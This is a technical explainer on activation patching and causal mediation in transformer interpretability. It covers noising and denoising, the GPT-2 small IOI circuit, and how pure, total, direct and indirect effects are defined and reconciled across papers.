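# Direct, indirect and total effects in neural networks, and normalised recovery

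## What is measured: components, patched activations and the logit difference

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of this work starts with localisation, the search for the parts of a network that matter for a particular behaviour. The standard tool for localisation is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copies the internal values of one part from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Causal tracing and interchange intervention are other names for much the same technique. Papers report the change as a direct, indirect or total effect, often rescaled so that 0 is the behaviour on the altered input and 1 is the behaviour on the original. The type of effect depends on what the researcher copied, into which run, and what could still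 change afterwards.

### A transformer as a sum of components

Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-style language models. Such a model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item as the possible next token. Exponentiating these logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities.

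The model keeps one vector for each token position as it turns tokens into logits. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Each block of the model then has an attention layer, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network. Both layers read from the stream and add their output to it. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones and gathers information in proportion to them. A head that puts most of its weight on a token is said to "attend to" that token. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers are the components whose effects researchers try to measure.

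Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write one layer as

$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

where $x_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the layer's $i$-th head, and each function includes the normalisation at its own input. Substituting layer into layer gives the stream at the end of a model with $L$ layers:

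$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_\ell \Big( \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell) \Big)$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, the final residual stream vector is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. A final layer normalisation centres and rescales this vector, and the unembedding matrix then maps it to logits.

Every term in the sum after the first is a function of the terms before it. Changing the output of a head in layer 3 therefore changes one term by a known amount, but it generally also changes everything that later layers compute. Much of the difference between one kind of effect and another is whether those later changes count as part of the head's effect.

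### The IOI task and its corrupted prompts

Most of the worked examples in this literature come from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and S1 and S2 denote the two occurrences of his name. END is the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

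Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names, using only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that prompts from the same template line up position by position. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because the correct name there has to score above every other token, not just the other name. GPT-2 small is now an old model, but researchers still use IOI as a test case because they know so much about how this model does it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call IOI the most common benchmark for localisation methods.

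Patching needs a second prompt that changes the answer. The original is the clean prompt, written $a$, and the altered one is the corrupted prompt, written $a'$. Two kinds of corruption are common for IOI.

One corruption swaps the roles of the two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, favour such replacements because the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary IOI sentence, so the model processes it in its ordinary way. They compared this method with another common one, adding random noise to a token's embedding. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the indirect object. After a swap, their attention follows the exchanged roles, but after noise it splits between the two names, at 0.26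 and 0.21. The noise removed the information about who gave the drink, but it also disrupted the mechanism that uses that information.

The other corruption, which Wang and colleagues introduced and called pABC, replaces the original names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer. This corruption is much stronger than the swap. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.03 under the swap and to 0.0005 under the three-name replacement.

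A patching experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. When one prompt swaps the names in the other, both still contain a repeated name, call for a name as the next word, and are in English. The components that compute those facts have the same activations in both runs, so the experiment can't find them. If one prompt instead uses three unrelated names, it has no repeated name, and the experiment can also find components that respond to repetition.

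### The logit difference

The outcome, written $Y$, is nearly always a difference between two logits. For the John and Mary prompt,

$$Y = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_L)$$

where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names and $\mathrm{LN}(x_L)$ is the normalised residual stream at END (a constant per token, if the model has one, adds a constant to $Y$). Researchers prefer this quantity because it is linear in the final normalised residual stream, so that what a component writes there adds to $Y$ or subtracts from it. A change that raises both answers equally also cancels out, which keeps a component that merely boosts every name from passing for one that picks the right name.

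$Y$ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on IOI, and on a prompt with exactly that value, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. On the corrupted prompt, $Y$ is still Mary's logit minus John's, regardless of the correct answer. Its average over many pairs is therefore negative when the corruption swaps the roles of the two names, with roughly the same magnitude as the clean average, and should be near zero when neither name occurs in the prompt.

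A single prompt can mislead because the model may favour one answer regardless of context. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary" because "John" is the more common token. That is a third of the logit difference in his example. Averaging over pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles removes this bias. $Y$ can also rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patch that does indiscriminate damage to the model lowers the logit of whatever the corrupted run was confident about, usually the wrong answer, and so looks like an improvement. They advise checking the individual logits too. The choice between logit difference, probability and other measures can also change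 which components an experiment identifies.

### One patching experiment, in both directions

Take as the component $M$ head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, written L9H9 (layers and heads count from zero). $M(a)$ is its activation, here its output at every position, when the model runs on the clean prompt, and $M(a')$ its activation on the corrupted one. Copying the clean activation into the corrupted run is denoising, and it takes three runs:

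1. Run the model on the clean prompt $a$ and save $M(a)$. The logit difference of this run is $Y(a)$.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt $a'$ and record $Y(a')$.
3. Run the model on $a'$ again. Up to layer 9 nothing differs from the previous run. Overwrite the output of L9H9 with the saved $M(a)$, let the rest of the model compute as usual on the altered stream, and read off the logit difference, $Y(a', M(a))$.

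If $Y(a', M(a))$ is well above $Y(a')$, the head's clean output has moved the corrupted run back towards Mary. Noising does the reverse. It saves $M(a')$ from the corrupted run and inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, which gives $Y(a, M(a'))$. The quantity of interest is then how far this outcome falls below $Y(a)$.

In this notation the first slot gives the prompt and the second gives the value that the experimenter forces on the component. With no second entry the component keeps its own value, so $Y(a)$ is the same as $Y(a, M(a))$. One component and one pair of prompts thus produce four outcomes:

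| Prompt | $M$ has its clean activation | $M$ has its corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, $a$ | $Y(a)$, the clean run | $Y(a, M(a'))$, noising |
| Corrupted, $a'$ | $Y(a', M(a))$, denoising | $Y(a')$, the corrupted run |

Components after $M$ recompute their values from a residual stream that now contains the patched activation, instead of keeping the values they had on the prompt in the first slot. The measured change therefore includes how these later components respond to the patch, which the notation leaves implicit.

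Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as testing whether an activation is enough to restore the clean behaviour, and noising as testing whether the model needs it to maintain that behaviour, and neither result implies the other. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. This is because the neuron's saved activation already contains the result of all the clean computation before it, while restoring only the head leaves the neuron without a clean "Peace".

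Experimenters repeat the procedure over all components of interest, which need not be heads. Nanda denoised the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time, using the swap corruption. In the early layers, only patching at the position of S2 restored the answer "Mary", as expected, since only that token differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved from there to the last token without passing through any position in between. This shows where the model holds the information about who the second subject is, but not what the model computes with it.

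### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Noising is a type of ablation, an intervention that removes a component's activation from a clean run to see what stops working. Types of ablation differ in what they replace the activation with.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over pABC prompts, separately for each template to keep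 the grammar intact.

Resample ablation inserts the activation from another prompt. When that prompt is the corrupted partner of the clean one, resample ablation and noising are the same operation. Resample ablation is the only one of the three that $Y(a, M(a'))$ correctly describes. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe, a mean is generally an activation that no input produces, so there is no $a'$ for which $M(a')$ equals the mean.

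### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components, of 26 heads that carry out most of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They sorted these heads into seven groups by what each head attends to and what it writes.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about John from S1 to the token after it |
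| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, attend back to S1 and write that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Do the same job by another route, attending from S2 to the token after S1, where the previous-token heads have written |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the name movers' attention away from John |
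| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are absent |

The evidence is stronger for some groups of heads than for others. It is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed these heads a name and decoded what they wrote, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also exist, but we can only guess why a model has them (perhaps they hedge against confident mistakes). Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold they used to select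 the group was arbitrary. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task when all of them after the first are removed.

The choice of corruption strongly affects which of these heads a patching experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three name movers when they swapped S2 and used the logit difference as the outcome. When they corrupted S1 and the indirect object instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by noising, the induction head L5H5 came second under the three-name corruption. Under the name swap, L5H5 and the other three induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

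## Total, direct and indirect effects when the input is the cause

Subtracting one outcome of a patching experiment from another gives a total, direct or indirect effect. These terms come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. A drug can act on a disease directly and also through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a birth-control pill that may directly cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy. The total effect combines the direct and indirect effects, so it can be near zero even if the pill is dangerous for women who would not have become pregnant anyway.

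In a patching experiment, the cause is the change of prompt from $a'$ to $a$, the mediator is the component $M$, and the outcome is the logit difference $Y$. The corrupted prompt corresponds to no treatment. The indirect effect is the part that passes through $M$, and the direct effect is the rest, so what counts as direct depends on the choice of $M$. If $M$ is the head L9H9, the direct effect of the prompt includes everything that reaches the output through the other heads and the MLP layers but bypasses L9H9.

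### Controlled and natural effects

The obvious way to measure a direct effect is to hold the mediator still. Pearl's main example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may in turn affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin, $m$, and compare treated patients with untreated ones. Writing $a$ for treatment and $a'$ for no treatment, this gives the controlled direct effect:

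$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m)$$

If the drug works better or worse with aspirin, each dose gives a different answer. The natural direct effect instead keeps each patient's aspirin at the level that this patient would have taken without the drug:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect keeps aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug. That level is zero, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero, because the drug works at that dose.

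Whether a researcher needs the controlled or the natural effect depends on the decision they are making. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effect with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches, and wonders if the drug will still work, needs the natural effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons and no single dose $m$ describes them all.

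Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding a variable constant can block the route through the mediator, but a direct route has no variable on it to hold. Pearl's natural indirect effect gets around this by withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

He also applies the idea to hiring. If employers could not learn an applicant's gender, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women would be the indirect effect of gender through qualifications.

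Work on neural networks uses both controlled and natural direct effects. If an experimenter sets a head's output to zero on both the clean and corrupted prompts, the difference between the two outcomes is a controlled direct effect with $m = 0$. Inserting the activation from the other prompt gives a natural effect. The distinction is slight for a single pair of prompts, since the natural direct effect is the controlled one at $m = M(a')$. It matters more for averages, because $M(a')$ varies from pair to pair while zero is fixed.

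### Pure and total effects

Natural effects come in two versions, because measuring one route means choosing a state for the other. Robins and Greenland had already distinguished them in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), where they called them "pure" and "total". A pure effect is the change along one route while the other stays in its corrupted state. For a total effect, the other route is in its clean state. Together with the total effect of the prompt itself, this makes five quantities:

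$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE} &= Y(a) - Y(a') \\
\mathrm{PIE} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\mathrm{TIE} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
\mathrm{PDE} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') \\
\mathrm{TDE} &= Y(a) - Y(a', M(a))
\end{aligned}
$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the total indirect effect (TIE). The same two patched runs also give the direct effects. Comparing the noised run with the corrupted one gives the pure direct effect (PDE), and comparing the clean run with the denoised one gives the total direct effect (TDE). The word "total" can be misleading, because the total indirect effect is not the total effect and may be much smaller.

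### Why medicine cannot observe these outcomes

Two of the four outcomes are "cross-world", meaning they combine values from two situations that can't both occur. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the health of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out, as Pearl reports, that measuring this would mean testing the same people twice, with and without the drug. This is rarely possible in practice, because a patient who has had the drug no longer counts as untreated. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't help, because it shows how much aspirin each group takes but not how much a particular treated patient would have taken without the drug.

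Medical researchers therefore need an assumption. Pearl's is that, among patients who are alike in certain measured respects, the amount of aspirin a person would take without the drug carries no information about how that person would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. It fails if, for example, severely ill patients take more aspirin and also respond worse, unless the researchers measure severity and compare patients of equal severity. In the simplest case, where no common causes disturb the comparison, the average natural direct effect becomes

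$$\mathrm{NDE} = \sum_m \big[\,E(Y \mid a, m) - E(Y \mid a', m)\,\big]\, P(m \mid a')$$

This is an average of the controlled effects at each dose, weighted by how common the dose is among untreated patients. A study can estimate every term on the right. The assumption behind the equation is harder to test, because it links a patient's aspirin dose in one situation to the same patient's recovery in another.

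A network needs no such assumption, because noising and denoising produce the two cross-world outcomes directly. The same model can run on both prompts, and only the saved activation carries over from one run to the next. For a given pair of prompts, each cross-world outcome can be computed exactly, so statistical uncertainty arises only when researchers generalise from a sample of prompts. The result may still be hard to interpret, because the patched run combines a residual stream from one prompt with an activation from another, and there may be no ordinary prompt that puts the model in that state.

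### One example, worked through

Suppose that the four runs for some component give the following logit differences (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Outcome | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $Y(a)$ | 3 |
| Corrupted | $Y(a')$ | −1 |
| Noising | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 2.6 |
| Denoising | $Y(a', M(a))$ | 1 |

The effects follow by subtraction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE} &= 3 - (-1) = 4 \\
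\mathrm{PIE} &= 1 - (-1) = 2 \\
\mathrm{TIE} &= 3 - 2.6 = 0.4 \\
\mathrm{PDE} &= 2.6 - (-1) = 3.6 \\
\mathrm{TDE} &= 3 - 1 = 2
\end{aligned}
$$

The component accounts for half of the total effect when measured by denoising, and a tenth when measured by noising. Both results are correct. Restoring the component in a corrupted run brings back 2 of the 4 logits, but corrupting it in a clean run removes only 0.4, presumably because the rest of the model can produce most of the effect without it.

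The total effect splits exactly into a direct and an indirect part in two ways, each of which pairs a pure effect with a total one:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{TIE} = 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{TDE} + \mathrm{PIE} = 2 + 2 = 4$$

Each sum splits the change from the corrupted outcome to the clean one into two steps. The first split changes the prompt and then the component, so the outcome goes from −1 to 2.6 to 3. The second changes the component first, so the outcome goes from −1 to 1 to 3. Adding the two pure effects gives $3.6 + 2 = 5.6$, which is 1.6 more than the total effect of 4, because both steps start from the corrupted run. The total direct and total indirect effects add up to 2.4, which is 1.6 less than the total effect.

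This gap is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 3 - 1 - 2.6 - 1 = -1.6$$

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take for an indirect effect is really a pure indirect effect plus an interaction. In symbols, $\mathrm{TIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$, or $0.4 = 2 - 1.6$. Putting this into the first split above gives the three-way decomposition:

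$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT} = 2 + 3.6 - 1.6 = 4$$

The same four numbers also fit a small equation. Let $x$ be 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, and let $z$ be 1 if $M$ has its clean activation and 0 if it has its corrupted one. Then

$$Y = -1 + 3.6\,x + 2\,z - 1.6\,xz$$

The coefficients of $x$ and $z$ are the two pure effects, and the coefficient of $xz$ is the interaction. If the interaction were zero, the pure and total versions of each effect would be equal, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect whichever versions were used. The interaction is always zero in a linear model. A transformer is not linear, and the size of its interaction depends on the model and the prompts.

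A positive interaction can be as misleading as a negative one. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero, yet the patient recovers. The whole effect is due to interaction, so the total direct effect and the total indirect effect are each equal to the whole effect.

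VanderWeele later divided the direct effect as well. The four-way decomposition in *A unification of mediation and interaction* (2014) starts from a controlled direct effect at some reference value $m^*$ of the mediator. The rest of the pure direct effect is then a second interaction, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula

$$\mathrm{INT_{ref}}(m^*) = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') - Y(a, m^*) + Y(a', m^*)$$

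This shows how a result from zero ablation relates to one from patching. Suppose the outcome with the component set to zero is 2.2 on the clean prompt and −1.2 on the corrupted one. The controlled direct effect is then 3.4, so the reference interaction is $3.6 - 3.4 = 0.2$, and the total effect is $3.4 + 0.2 - 1.6 + 2 = 4$. For the same component and prompts, setting the activation to zero instead of $M(a')$ changes the direct effect from 3.6 to 3.4.

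Adding a second mediator creates more ways to define an indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of the indirect effect through one mediator alone, because each of the other three routes (direct, through the second mediator, and through both) can be in either of two states.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, which is 2 in the example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same name for the total indirect effect, which is 0.4. They follow VanderWeele's convention and explain that it suits current practice, since noising is now more common than denoising. To tell which effect is meant, a reader has to check in the formula which prompt the model runs on while the experimenter changes the mediator.

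| Quantity | Example | Pearl's term | Vaidvanathan and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 2 | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| TIE | 0.4 | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with the sign flipped | Natural indirect effect |
| PDE | 3.6 | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect |
| TDE | 2 | Natural direct effect of the reverse change, with the sign flipped | (none) |

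Pearl doesn't name the total versions separately because he gets them by reversing the direction of the change. His natural indirect effect of going from $a$ to $a'$ is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a) = -0.4$. He proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus this reversed indirect effect, $3.6 - (-0.4) = 4$, which is the first of the two splits above. So whether an experiment measures a pure or a total effect also depends on which prompt the experimenter treats as the starting point.

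### Gender bias in GPT-2, 2020

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models. They studied gender bias in five sizes of GPT-2, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their outcome was a ratio of probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

For a profession that people associate with men, they put "she" on top, so that a value below 1 always means a stereotyped prediction. The intervention, which they named set-gender, replaces the profession with a word whose gender goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". With "null" for the unchanged prompt and $z$ for the mediator, the effects are

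$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,y_{\text{set-gender}} / y_{\text{null}} - 1\,\big] \\
\mathrm{NDE} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,y_{\text{set-gender},\, z_{\text{null}}} / y_{\text{null}} - 1\,\big] \\
\mathrm{NIE} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{set-gender}}} / y_{\text{null}} - 1\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. These are Pearl's definitions, and so pure effects, but on a proportional scale. The unchanged prompt is the starting point, and the activation from the "man" prompt goes into the "nurse" run. Someone who thought of the "nurse" prompt as the clean one would call the same run noising.

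For "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect for this prompt is therefore $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

Vig and colleagues studied two kinds of mediator, neurons and attention heads. A neuron here is a single entry of the model's vectors at the position of the profession word. For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 templates with 169 professions. For attention heads, they used the existing Winobias and Winogender sentence sets. A typical Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). In these prompts, the intervention changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is a head's attention weights from that last word,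 not the head's output.

| Model | TE, professions | Sum of single-neuron indirect effects | TE, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

A GPT-2 small with random weights had total effects of only 0.12 on the professions and 0.07 on Winobias, so the bias comes from training. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all the neurons.

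The separate indirect effects of the heads summed to within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads at once. For neurons, the sum was far too small, as the table shows. Changing every neuron at the profession word is the same as changing the word itself, so the joint indirect effect must equal the total effect, which is 112.3 in GPT-2 small, but the neurons' separate effects add up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically.

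The proportional scale can produce such a gap without any synergy, which weakens that conclusion. If a hundred neurons each raised $y$ by 4.8%, independently of one another, their separate effects would sum to 4.8, but together they would multiply $y$ by about 109. On a logarithmic scale, which is the scale of the logit difference, the same effects would add. Whether effects interact therefore depends on the outcome measure, and a study that finds an interaction in probability ratios may find none in logits.

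On Winobias, the total effect was close to the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear. They showed that this follows if the indirect effect is the same whichever prompt the model runs on, so that PIE equals TIE. A line fitted to the two quantities across every head and example had a slope of 1.04, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. The scale may again be part of the explanation. If effects add on the logarithmic scale, then $1 + \mathrm{TE} = (1 + \mathrm{NDE})(1 + \mathrm{NIE})$ for each prompt, and the effects on Winobias are so small that the product $\mathrm{NDE} \cdot \mathrm{NIE}$ adds little to the total. Another reason, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, is that the two prompts differ by a single pronoun, which leaves little room for interaction.

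### Syntax and facts, 2021 and 2022

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). The intervention switched the subject between singular and plural, and the outcome compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Larger models did not always prefer the right form more strongly. The indirect effects of neurons suggested two mechanisms for agreement, depending on syntactic structure. The models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures.

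Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to obscure the subject, then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and one position at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer. This is denoising, and their "indirect effect" is a PIE.

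Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, which is the average total effect. In the middle of the network, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, at the last token of the subject in layer 15. When they restored only MLP outputs, over a window of neighbouring layers, the peak at that token was 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They took this as evidence that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject.

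The peak of 8.7 points is a little under half of the total effect of 18.6 points. The residual stream at layer 15 contains most of what was already there at layer 14, so the effects of neighbouring layers overlap and need not sum to the total. We therefore can't infer that the other half lies elsewhere. A PIE also doesn't measure how far the probability would fall if only this state were corrupted. The figures depend on the noise too, which, as Zhang and Nanda later found on the IOI task, disrupts a model's mechanism as well as removing information.

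### The definition in current use

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, give the current statement of the framework. They treat mechanistic interpretability as a search for causal graphs that explain how a model's internal computations mediate its outputs, and they sort the field by the kind of mediator, from single neurons to whole layers. Their indirect effect compares an ordinary run on an input $x$ with a run on the same input in which the experimenter sets the mediator to another value, $v'$:

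$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(x) - Y(x, v')$$

If $x$ is the clean prompt and $v'$ the corrupted activation, this is the TIE, or 0.4 in the example above. If $x$ is the corrupted prompt and $v'$ the clean activation, it is the PIE with its sign reversed, or −2. In the survey's illustration, the order of subtraction is reversed, with the ordinary outcome subtracted from the patched one, so 0.4 becomes −0.4. A negative indirect effect in a paper may therefore reflect only the order of subtraction.

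The definition is also wider than Pearl's, because it covers zero ablation, mean ablation and adding noise to the original value, as well as resample ablation. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice among these strongly affects which components a study identifies. When the replacement value is a constant, there is no second prompt, so the result is the effect of changing the component rather than a share of the effect of changing one prompt into another.

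## Total, direct and indirect effects when a component is the cause

Many papers treat a component's activation as the cause in every patching experiment, even when the replacement activation comes from a second prompt. Researchers keep the original prompt fixed, replace the activation, and measure how much the outcome changes. "Total", "direct" and "indirect" then have different meanings than they do when the prompt is the cause, so the same number can have different names in different papers.

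### Three effects of one component

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out these definitions in a study of factual recall in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Let $m = M(a)$ be the component's output in the ordinary run on prompt $a$, and let $m'$ be the output that an experimenter puts in its place, for example $M(a')$. Let $d$ be the outputs of all later components in the ordinary run, and $d'$ the outputs that they compute after the replacement. A third slot in $Y$ gives the values forced on the later components. Without it, they compute their own. The three effects are then

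$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE}_M &= Y(a, m') - Y(a) \\
\mathrm{DE}_M &= Y(a, m', d) - Y(a) \\
\mathrm{IE}_M &= Y(a, m, d') - Y(a)
\end{aligned}
$$

An ordinary ablation measures the component's total effect, $\mathrm{TE}_M$, because the change spreads through the rest of the model. For the direct effect, later components keep their original outputs, so only $M$'s own contribution changes at the end of the model. For the indirect effect, $M$'s own contribution stays as it was, and later components output what they would have output if $M$ had changed.

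Papers compute the indirect effect in different ways. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, take $d'$ from the ablated run, as above. They replace a head's output, run the model to the end, and at that point subtract the replacement and add the original output back. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, take the difference between the measured total and direct effects.

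The formula that McGrath and colleagues print is different again, because it gives the later components the values they have on the alternative prompt. In the notation above, $d'$ becomes $D(a')$, where $D$ stands for the later components. On another prompt, every other earlier component changes too, so the later components change for many reasons unrelated to $M$. By this formula, even a head whose output no later component uses could have a large indirect effect. The formula may just be loose notation. The accompanying text uses the term "ablation values", which could also mean values from the ablated run, and in their experiments McGrath and colleagues do measure how later layers respond in that run.

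### One experiment, two names

If the prompt is the cause, the drop in the outcome after noising one head is the total indirect effect. If the head is the cause, the same drop is the head's total effect, with the sign reversed because McGrath and colleagues subtract the ordinary outcome from the patched one:

$$\mathrm{TE}_M = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a) = -\mathrm{TIE}$$

Denoising works the same way, except that the ordinary run uses the corrupted prompt and the two usages give the effect the same sign. The table shows how the terms in the two usages correspond, with values from the invented example, where the outcomes were 3 (clean), −1 (corrupted), 2.6 (noised) and 1 (denoised).

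| Experiment | Name if the prompt is the cause | Name if the component is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change the whole prompt | Total effect (4) | None |
| Noise $M$, recompute later components | Total indirect effect (0.4) | Total effect (−0.4) |
| Denoise $M$, recompute later components | Pure indirect effect (2) | Total effect, in the corrupted run (2) |
| Change the prompt, hold $M$ at its corrupted value | Pure direct effect (3.6) | None |
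| Change the prompt, hold $M$ at its clean value | Total direct effect (2) | None |
| Noise $M$, hold later components at their clean values | Part of the total indirect effect | Direct effect |
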